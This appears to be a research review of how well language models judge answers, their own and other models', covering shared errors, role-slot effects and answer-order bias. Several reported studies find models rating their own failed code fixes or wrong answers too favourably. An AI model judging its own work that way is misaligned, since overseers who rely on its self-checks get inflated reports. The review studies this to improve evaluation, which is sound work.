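Suppose a judge solves each problem again and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches its own new answer. It then accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake. Say it repeats 60% of its own wrong answers but 15% of another model's. In the table, both models answer 70% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers from either.

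| Source of the answers | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Gap | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 40% | 60% | −10 points | 75.7% |
| Another model | 85% | 82.5% | +12.5 points | 92.6% |

The gap changes sign even though the judge follows the same procedure. The 15% could arise if the judge fails on 30% of the problems the other model got wrong and gives the same wrong answer on half of those. Both rates tend to be higher for the judge's own errors, since it has already failed on those problems. A model is also likely to repeat its right answers, so its TPR may be higher on its own answers, which would offset some of the loss.

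In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model makes every time it answers a question. They had models answer each science or trivia question 16 times and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong in the same way. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. They are also harder for the model to detect. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own trivia answers, its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 80% when the wrong answers varied between attempts and 68% when they were self-consistent.

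*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often six small open models repeated their wrong answers to questions about medical images. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Some tests used a temperature of 0, so the rate may be lower with more varied sampling.

### Verification within and across model families

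Lu and colleagues compared how well models verify their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as Llama 3), and answers from other families. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Two benchmarks contained maths problems, four contained commonsense or academic questions, and three contained generated puzzles (Sudoku, matrix multiplication and logical formulas to satisfy). Verifiers reasoned before giving a verdict.

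The main comparison covered the 21 models with post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. Models that solved problems better were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their family and slightly fewer of those from other families. Verifier gain was smallest in self-verification, where it did not rise with the model's accuracy. It rose slightly with accuracy within families and was largest across families.

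Lu and colleagues then tested whether similarity between models explained the pattern. For 12 of the models, they converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the verifier's solutions were to the other model's. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose when the two models came from different families, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the other model's text, gave the same results for false acceptances and for gains across families.

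The post-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models solved more problems than their base versions but accepted more of their own wrong answers. Post-training reduced their gain from self-verification and increased their gain from verifying other model families' answers. Verification gains were larger for maths, Sudoku and logical formulas than for knowledge questions, consistent with Song and colleagues' results.

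These results are consistent with shared errors, but they could also have other causes. Zhou and colleagues found that a strong generator's errors are harder for any judge to reject. A strong model verifying its own answers judges only these harder errors, whereas its cross-family average includes errors from much weaker models. Verifier gain also shrinks as the generator's accuracy approaches 100%, so a strong model would gain less from filtering its own answers than from filtering weaker models' answers, even if it judged every model's errors equally well.

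The family labels may have the opposite effect, making the difference between families look smaller than it is. All four DeepSeek models in the experiment are Qwen models retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so some pairs labeled cross-family are closely related.

### Errors that different models share

Using a different model as the judge reduces shared error but does not eliminate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate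 models even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture.

The overlap can be larger still in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Overlap seems much lower when models write their own answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. However, that percentage includes questions that Llama answered correctly, while the higher figures cover only questions that both models got wrong.

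Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, linked this overlap to judges' verdicts. They measured two models' similarity by how often the models agree, with the usual correction for chance. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. The published measure uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of their final choices.

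Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' free-form answers without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The marks combine right and wrong answers, so a bias toward a familiar style could also have contributed.

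### Checking during generation

Another reason recent models gain little from self-verification, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that they already check their work while answering. The researchers searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. The search cannot show whether a model really checked its work or whether checking changed the answer, and the four families differ in many other ways. Still, the results suggest that a reasoning model's generation score partly reflects judging.

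If a model checks its work while answering, this can reverse the gap between how well it generates answers and how well it judges them. Suppose 60% of a model's first drafts are right, and it accepts 90% of right drafts and rejects 60% of wrong ones. It replaces each rejected draft with a second draft, which is also right 60% of the time. Its final accuracy is then 72%. Of every 100 final answers, 28 are wrong, and 16 of those have already passed the check. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it will accept those 16 again in a separate round of verification, so it can catch errors only among the other 12.

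| | Generation score | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking while answering | 60% | 90% | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| One check while answering | 72% | 97.5% | 26% | 62% | −10 points |

The model is no worse at judging any given answer in the second row, but it has already removed the errors it can detect, so those that remain are unusually hard to detect. Researchers can check for this effect by also scoring the first complete answer in the model's reasoning. Switching the reasoning off is simpler, but it also removes the other benefits of reasoning.

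Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, examined how training a model to generate answers affects its ability to judge them, and vice versa. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) on maths problems. They rewarded one version for correct answers and the other only for correct verdicts on its own answers.

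Training the models to generate did not improve their self-verification, even on the same problems. Chen and colleagues also had the models judge a fixed set of solutions from a DeepSeek model, which controls for the possibility that the models became better judges but faced harder errors as their own answers improved. On this set, generation training changed their accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, an average of almost zero, while training on verdicts raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The gap therefore depends partly on which skill a model's training rewarded.

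Training models to judge answers did help them generate better ones. Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to generate, and used 24–74% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models getting better at noticing mistakes as they reason. If so, judging skill contributes to the generation score. General practice at reasoning about maths could also explain the result.

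The models were small and the problems were all mathematical. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen's full post-training improved its verification of answers from other model families, so the lack of transfer from generation to judging may not hold for larger training runs.

### When the judge can see the true answer

*Chronologic* seems to conflict with the evidence that models struggle to reject their own errors. Its tasks include writing dialogue for a character in an 1892 novel and a passage that could have appeared in a religious periodical of 1903. When reasoning models chose between the real text and one of their own answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1, they picked the real text 71–84% of the time.

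Choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone. In signal detection theory, a judge with sensitivity d′ chooses the correct answer from a pair with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. When the same judge sees one answer at a time, its balanced accuracy is at most Φ(d′/2). In this model, scores of 71–84% on pairs correspond to a balanced accuracy of no more than 65–76% on single answers.

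The true answer may also give the judge information that it lacked. A model that would accept "Sydney" as the capital of Australia may recognise that Canberra is correct when it sees both names. Even an alternative that may be wrong can help by showing the judge what to check. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for verifying long tasks, gives this as one reason why a model can improve on its own work, since several attempts expose conflicting values that the verifier can investigate.

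Jin and colleagues tested a version of this idea without supplying the true answer. Their models answered each image question again and turned any disagreement with the first answer into a narrow question about the image. A fresh run of the same model then answered the narrow question without seeing either earlier answer. This worked better than solving the problem again and comparing answers, with an average balanced accuracy of 61% versus 53%. Ordinary self-verification averaged 56%.

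The choice of answers probably made the *Chronologic* test easier. Claude models had scored the answers by comparing them with reference texts, including the real one, and the tested models may have detected the same flaws that gave the weak answers their low scores. The experiment also did not include other models' weak answers, so it cannot show whether a model's own errors are harder for it to reject. Testing this would require each model to choose between the real text and weak answers from several models, including itself.

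### Crossing judges and generators

Every model should judge every model's answers, to separate shared error from the difficulty of the errors. In the table, B's errors are 10 points harder to reject than A's, B is 10 points stricter than A as a judge, and each model's TNR is 20 points lower on its own errors.

| Judge | TNR on A's errors | TNR on B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 40% |

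Judge A's results alone suggest a 10-point penalty for judging one's own errors, and judge B's alone suggest 30 points. Both estimates are off because B's errors are harder to judge. Their average is the true penalty, 20 points, because the differences in difficulty and strictness cancel out.

Jin and colleagues used this design on a larger scale. Their six models judged 20,394 wrong answers, including their own, without being told which model had written each one. A statistical model adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how acceptable each generator's errors were to judges in general. All six judges were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. At these ratios, a judge that would accept another model's error 60% of the time would accept its own 78% to 93% of the time.

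A judge could also accept its own errors because of a separate bias towards its own style. In a follow-up with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Jin and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers in both groups, but by 7 points more when the answers were wrong. This suggests that a general preference is not the whole explanation. However, two of the six judges favoured their right answers slightly more than their wrong ones.

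Crossing works best when the generators are about equally accurate. In the example, averaging cancels the difference in difficulty only if B's errors are harder by the same amount for both judges, and a weak judge may struggle more than a strong one with a strong generator's errors. Matching the generators on accuracy makes such an imbalance less likely and makes their verifier gains comparable. Researchers can match more closely by using only problems that both generators got wrong. They should separately report cases where both gave the same wrong answer, since a judge's own error then differs little from the other model's.

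Such matching is feasible because accuracy and shared error can vary independently. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was under a second model and used this to predict errors. On exam questions, the prediction worked about as well when the two models were similarly accurate as when the second was much stronger. On trivia questions, a stronger second model improved the prediction. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had nearly equal trivia scores, the AUC was 42%, worse than guessing, which they attribute to shared failures. When they instead asked the second model for an explicit verdict on whether an exam answer was right, the average AUC was only 52%.

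Starting a new session with the same model is not a substitute for using a different one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate review sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for sessions with different models. Changing the context and information given to the same model had no clear effect on which errors it found.

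## The same answer shown as the model's own or as someone else's

A model may correct a wrong answer that a user sends it, but fail to correct the same answer when it appears as the model's own earlier reply. If an experiment shows a judge its own answers as past replies and other models' answers as user messages, the scores combine the effect of who wrote an answer with the effect of where it appears. The control is to hold the text fixed and change only its place in the conversation.

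### Roles in a conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that give each part a role. The system role contains the developer's standing instructions, the user role contains what the person writes, and the assistant role contains the model's replies. The tool role contains output from programs the model has called, such as a calculator. Researchers can put any text in any role, so the model may not have written the text in the assistant role.

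Training gives a model more practice at correcting users than at correcting itself. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in datasets used to train chat models. The median example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models.

### The blind-spot rate

Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Each item paired a question with a wrong answer or a faulty solution. The error appeared either in the user's message, which the model then answered, or in the assistant's turn, which the model then continued. Each model's score was the share of items on which it reached the right final answer.

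| Dataset | Errors | Items | Error in user's message | Error in assistant slot | Assistant slot, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | Wrong answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | Mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into school maths solutions | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | Mistakes that language models made on harder maths problems | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

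The blind-spot rate is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant slot / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The rate averaged 64.5%. Because it is a ratio, it can be high even when the difference in accuracy is small. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 18.1% to 2.0%, a rate of 89% but a difference of 16 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 15.4%, a rate of 75% but a difference of 46 percentage points.

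Adding "Wait" after the error in the assistant slot cut the average rate by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though by less. The models were therefore already able to correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

Tsui also altered the models' internal activity instead of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui calculated the average difference in activity between the two conditions, then subtracted it while the model processed an error in the assistant slot. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, almost halfway to the 65.2% it scored when the error came from the user. A random change of the same size raised it to only 2.8%.

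This is good evidence that something about the assistant slot suppresses correction, but the label may not be the only cause. A user's message calls for a reply, but a model can end its turn after a finished answer in the assistant slot. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from position in the conversation. Adding "Wait" also changes the position, because it leaves the model in the middle of a sentence that it has to continue.

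The benchmark also contains only incorrect answers, so it cannot measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model becoming more likely to reject any answer.

### The same claim under five labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to check their work in every condition, so the models could not just stop. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the cases in which the model failed to correct the claim. Then they told it to audit its reasoning and correct any wrong intermediate result before giving a final answer.

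In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other four, the researchers added a copy just before the audit instruction, presented as a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", a calculator's output, or a system message in a block labelled "memory". A program confirmed that the claim was byte-for-byte identical in every condition. Qwen2.5-72B, also one of the models tested, then judged whether each response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

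The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 cases each. In 10 combinations, at least one label significantly increased explicit correction, and the largest gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 points. Nine combinations still had a significant gain after adjustment for the number of comparisons. The table gives the share of wrong claims that models explicitly corrected in seven of the combinations.

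| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Plain user message | Calculator output | System "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), maths | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
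| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

The label that worked best varied, and attributing the claim to an outside source did not always get the model to correct it. In maths, for example, Llama almost never corrected the claim when it appeared as a calculator's output.

Some role labels also fail to reach the model. Gemma-3-12B's chat format has no tool role and turns system messages into user messages. The calculator's output therefore disappeared from the prompt, and the model's correction rate stayed at the baseline of 30%. A researcher who did not inspect the final prompt could mistake this for evidence that the tool role has no effect.

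### Boundary, role or the word "memory"?

Besides changing the role, the added copy repeats the claim, moves it closer to the audit instruction and sets it apart from the surrounding text. With Qwen2.5-72B on maths, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate of explicit correction only from 16.7% to 23.3%, so repetition and position explain little of the gain.

To measure the effect of setting the claim apart, Chen and colleagues used a ladder of wrappers on the same 30 cases.

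| Wrapper around the added claim | Explicit correction |
|---|---|
| No added copy | 16.7% |
| Square brackets | 33.3% |
| The prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| A neutral tag, "x", with no role label | 40.0% |
| A system message with the tag "memory" | 70.0% |

They attribute the first 23 points of the gain to a visible boundary and the next 30 to the role label, but the last step changes both the role and the word in the tag. When they kept the system role and replaced "memory" with a nonsense word, the rate was 30%, no higher than with the wrappers that had no role label. The rate was 63% with "retrieved" and 50–53% with "context", "reference" and "note". The last 30 points therefore seem to depend on a tag that identifies the kind of text, and the system role alone adds nothing measurable.

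The user and calculator conditions each gave 43.3% on these cases, barely above the 40% for a neutral tag, which suggests that the role itself had little effect. The role may matter more for other models and tasks, such as Llama on logic puzzles, but the ladder covered only Qwen on maths.

### Flagging an error and getting the answer right

A model can fail this test without being misled by the wrong claim. When the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly corrected it in 17% of cases but gave the right final answer in 77%. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly corrected the claim but gave the right final answer in 70% of cases. Both models often redid the calculation without mentioning the mistake.

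None of the labels significantly changed either model's final accuracy on maths. With the "memory" label, Qwen's final accuracy rose by 3 points and Llama's fell by 13, even though Llama's explicit corrections rose by 87 points. With 30 cases each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to name and reject parts of their own reasoning. This failure matters when a person or program needs to know where the error was, but it is narrower than being unable to verify claims.

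The audit instruction may explain why Tsui found a large effect on final answers and Chen and colleagues did not. With the error in the assistant slot, Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer in 27.5% of GSM8K-SC cases, which had no instruction to check, and in 70% of the audited maths cases. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 58% and 77%. The errors and problems differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the assistant slot mainly affecting whether a model starts checking.

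Role can still affect final answers under some prompts. In a separate test with maths problems that Qwen had already solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from an external role. Adding one sentence that told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the adoption rate for claims in the memory block to 70%.

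Chen and colleagues' cases, like Tsui's, contain only wrong claims. Suppose Qwen rejects 5% of correct claims in its own reasoning, and the "memory" label raises that to 58%. Its balanced accuracy would be 56% either way, even though it caught 70% of wrong claims with the label and 17% without it. The label would have made Qwen stricter but no better at telling correct claims from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues say the rate of false corrections should be measured next.

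### Errors that models make themselves

An error inserted into the assistant turn is an imperfect substitute for one the model made itself. Planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones, and models also react differently to text they did not write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models predict the next word with more certainty after their own text than after another model's text in the assistant turn. Some models can also report that text was inserted. In Wang, Mahajan and colleagues' (2026) *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of inserted passages that contradicted its preferences, without falsely flagging any of its own.

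Tsui also tested natural errors by collecting wrong answers from three small models and showing each model its own errors in a user's message. The models corrected 4–11% of them. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 6% of its own maths errors, compared with 58% of the errors in PRM800K-SC, which came from other models. The two sets contained different problems, and the model had already failed the problems in its own set. But the result shows that moving an error into a user's message does little when the model cannot solve the problem or repeats its mistake.

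Role made a clearer difference in Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues' (2026) *Self-Attribution Bias*, which varied where an answer appeared in the conversation separately from who wrote it. Models wrote fixes for real software bugs and then rated how likely the fixes were to be correct, and the software's own tests determined which ones worked. When the model saw its fix in a new conversation, as part of a user's message, the AUC for telling working fixes from failed ones was 99%. It fell to 92% when the fix appeared as the model's previous reply, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. When the fixes came from a different model, the AUC stayed at 99% in the latter two formats.

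This experiment gives stronger evidence about judging than the other two, because it used the models' own errors and included correct answers. The models inflated their ratings of failed fixes more than those of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart and lowered the AUC. A uniform shift towards leniency would not have lowered it.

Telling a model who wrote a text had much less effect than changing where the text appeared in the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues kept insecure code in the user's message and changed only the statement about its author, average risk ratings typically moved by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, did find an effect of stated authorship. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then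 let it reconsider after seeing advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when that choice was hidden. When they told Gemma that the first choice came from another model, the figures were 33.2% and 31.3%, so seeing the choice no longer made Gemma less likely to change its answer. These figures measure how often Gemma changed its answer, not its accuracy, since the first choice was often right.

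### Reasoning models

Reasoning models mostly correct planted errors wherever they appear. Tsui found that their blind-spot rates were near zero, and sometimes below it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20B corrected 77% of the claims in its own reasoning and did not improve significantly with any label. DeepSeek-R1 corrected every claim in all 57 trials. But reasoning does not always remove the effect. Qwen3-30B, also a reasoning model, gained 30 points from the "memory" label.

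In Khullar and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the risk of code it had written, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. One possible reason is that any errors left in a reasoning model's answer are ones it already missed when checking its work.

### Controlling for role

Role can explain a failure of self-verification only to the extent that the model judges the same answer correctly when it appears elsewhere in the conversation. By that standard, role explains nearly all of the AUC lost in Khullar and colleagues' software test, but few of the small models' failures to correct their own errors in Tsui's test. Role cannot explain Jin and colleagues' results, because their judges favoured their own errors without being told which model had written them.

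When comparing generation with judging, researchers should put each candidate answer in a user message in a new conversation, whoever wrote it. If the aim is to predict how a model will review its own work during a task, they should also test the model with its answer left in the assistant slot. Testing answers from both the judge and another model in the user and assistant slots would separate the effect of the slot from the effect of shared errors. Including both right and wrong answers would distinguish a change in the judge's ability from a change in its strictness.

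## Answer order, labels and output format

A judge that compares candidate answers sees them in some order, usually labelled with letters, and has to return its verdict in a format that a program can read. The order, labels and format can each change the verdict without changing how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. Ahmad and colleagues showed that the mix of verdicts in the prompt's worked examples can do the same. The resulting errors mainly affect measurements of judging, because a model that writes an answer freely has no list of options whose order or labels could bias it.

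A judge that favours one answer position will score too high if the right answer appears there more often than chance, and too low if it appears there less often. Balancing the positions removes this distortion, but a preference strong enough to override the judge's assessment of the answers will still make it choose some wrong ones.

### A preference for the place or for the letter

In 2023, moving the right answer to a different option could change a model's multiple-choice score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, all now obsolete, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On MMLU's exam questions, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always option A and 41.2% when it was always option D. If the model had scored 55% when generating answers, its multiple-choice score would be 13 points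 higher than that with the right answer at A and 14 points lower with it at D.

A model could favour the first place in the list or the letter A itself, and an ordinary test cannot separate the two because A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated them by shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and, in another test, by removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option. They measured the bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across positions of the right answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of its bias came from the letters. Telling the model to consider the options without bias did not help.

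Other models did not fit this pattern as well. LLaMA-30B still strongly preferred certain positions after the letters were removed, and the bias of two Llama-2 models rose slightly. For the open models, removing the letters also meant that the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' full text instead of single letters, so the drop in bias could partly come from this change.

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe (short for debiasing with prior estimation). It treats the probability that a model gives to a letter as a product:

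observed probability of a letter ∝ prior preference for the letter × belief in the option behind it.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and show each one several times, rotating the options so that every option stands behind every letter once.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its observed probability over the rotations. Every option contributes once to every letter's average, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter and cancel out when the results are rescaled to sum to 1. What remains is the model's prior preference on that question.
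3. Average these preferences over the sample.
4. Show each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the average preference for that letter, and choose the letter with the highest result.

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. The model gives the letter A a probability of 90% when A is the label for X and 80% when A is the label for Y, so it chooses A both times. The odds on A are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 6 to 1, which is the model's prior preference for A. Dividing both odds by 6 leaves 1.5 to 1 in favour of X in each order, so the model's belief in X is 60%.

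Compared with asking each four-option question once, PriDe needs only 15% more queries with a 5% sample, while rotating the options on every question needs four times as many. PriDe removes the combined bias toward certain letters and positions but does not separate the two. It assumes that the model's underlying probability for each answer does not depend on the order of the options, and that the bias is similar across questions.

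PriDe corrects the probabilities of the first token in the reply, but that token may not reflect the model's answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, told four small chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. They compared the answer each model wrote with the letter that had the highest first-token probability. The two disagreed in 10% of cases for Mistral-7B, 35% for Llama-2 13B, 51% for Llama-2 7B and 57% for Gemma-7B. One reason is that a reply may open with a word such as "Sure" or "Answer" before it gives the letter.

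Gemma scored 30.2% by its first token and 50.8% by its written answer. Reading only the first token would have lowered its selection score, and so its gap, by more than 20 points. For Gemma and Llama-2 7B, the written answers were also less sensitive to the position of the right answer than the first-token answers were, even after PriDe had corrected them. Some of the bias measured in early chat models therefore came from how researchers read the answers. The remedy is to score what the model writes, as researchers already do for generation.

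### Separating the candidate from the slot

The swap control shows the judge the same two candidates in both orders. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, used it to split each pair of verdicts into a preference for a candidate and a preference for a slot. Their judges gave verdicts from +2, a strong win for the answer in the first slot, to −2, a strong win for the answer in the second. If q is the judge's preference for a candidate and b its preference for the first slot, then

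verdict with the candidate first = q + b,

verdict with the candidate second = −q + b.

Half the difference between the two verdicts is q, and half their sum is b. Suppose a judge returns +2 when the right answer comes first and +1 when it comes second. It chose the first slot both times, so if it could only answer "first" or "second", its verdicts would contradict each other. The graded verdicts give q = (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and b = (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The judge slightly prefers the right answer, but its preference for the first slot is three times as strong. Verdicts vary randomly, so researchers need to average over many pairs.

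Gondara and colleagues did this for 500 candidate answers to ordinary user requests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B both had a slot preference of −0.33, towards the second slot, while Nemotron-3-Nano-30B's was +0.89, towards the first. They also had the judges compare an answer with itself. Nemotron called this a tie only 42% of the time and otherwise strongly preferred the first slot, with an average verdict of +0.92.

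When the two answers were identical, DeepSeek called a tie 96% of the time and Qwen nearly 100%. A constant slot preference of −0.33 would have shown up there too, so these two judges' preference must depend on the answers being compared. The formula therefore describes their average behaviour but can't reliably correct an individual verdict.

Slot preferences can also distort a comparison of more than two answers. Gondara and colleagues ran a tournament in which the judge compared every pair of answers once, always with the earlier-listed answer in the first slot. Nemotron's winner was the first of four listed answers 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Researchers who choose among a model's own answers in this way should put each answer in each slot equally often.

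### One order, two orders or agreement in both

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was the same text with a methodological flaw added. Judges saw each pair in both orders and chose the sounder design each time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual verdicts but in both orders on only 43% of pairs. This implies that it was right in exactly one order on about 46% of pairs and wrong in both on about 11%.

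When judges were right in only one of the two orders, it was often the one with the sound proposal first. The table shows what Opus 4.6 would score under different rules if that had been true in every such case. The last column corrects each score for chance.

| Scoring rule | Score | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, right answer always first | 89% | 50% | 78% |
| One order, right answer always second | 43% | 50% | −14% |
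| Average over both orders | 66% | 50% | 32% |
| Right in both orders | 43% | 25% | 24% |

Scoring each pair of answers in one randomly chosen order has the same expected result as averaging over both orders, but it adds sampling error and cannot show how often the verdict depends on the order.

Requiring agreement in both orders lowers a judge's score by an amount that depends on how it guesses. Suppose two judges recognise the right answer in 60% of pairs. On the rest, one guesses at random each time and the other always picks the first slot. Both average 80% over the two orders, but the first is right in both orders on 70% of pairs and the second on only 60%. The agreement rule also requires the judge to succeed twice, while the generation score usually requires one success. This makes the gap too negative unless the model must also generate the right answer twice.

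A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers may still have a sound reason for the right verdict. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the right verdict identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that had a description of the flaw. The judge seems to have noticed the flaw but given it less weight in the other order. Average accuracy over both orders is therefore the better score for the gap, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders is useful to report beside it as a measure of reliability.

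If the judge returns probabilities or graded verdicts, researchers can also average them across both answer orders before picking the winner. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) did this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Averaging removed the slot preference, doubled the cost, and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

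Judging candidates one at a time avoids order effects but is harder. When Ebadian and colleagues had models rate each proposal separately from 0 to 100, every model did worse than in the pairwise test, by 4 to 19 points, although chance was 50% in both. Opus 4.6's score fell the least, probably because order had already lowered its pairwise score. A researcher who switches from pairs to single ratings to remove position bias will therefore usually also lower the gap by making the task harder.

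### How much order matters in 2026

The size of the effect varies widely between judges and with how researchers measure it. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answers to open-ended requests, and measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first slot was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The study switched off built-in reasoning in seven of the models, including GPT-5.4, so their results may not apply to normal use.

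This measure equals half the difference between the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot in both orders and the share on which it picks the second slot in both orders. Flips in opposite directions therefore cancel out. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, after controlling the summaries' length. When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b picked the first slot in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 12.3%. Its departure from one half was only 0.005, although nearly a quarter of its verdicts changed with the order.

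Across the four judges and two layouts, such flips occurred in 24% to 53% of pairs. Judges usually favoured the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot twice on 52% of pairs when the article came first, but on 7% when the article came last. A judge's position bias may therefore reverse when the prompt layout changes.

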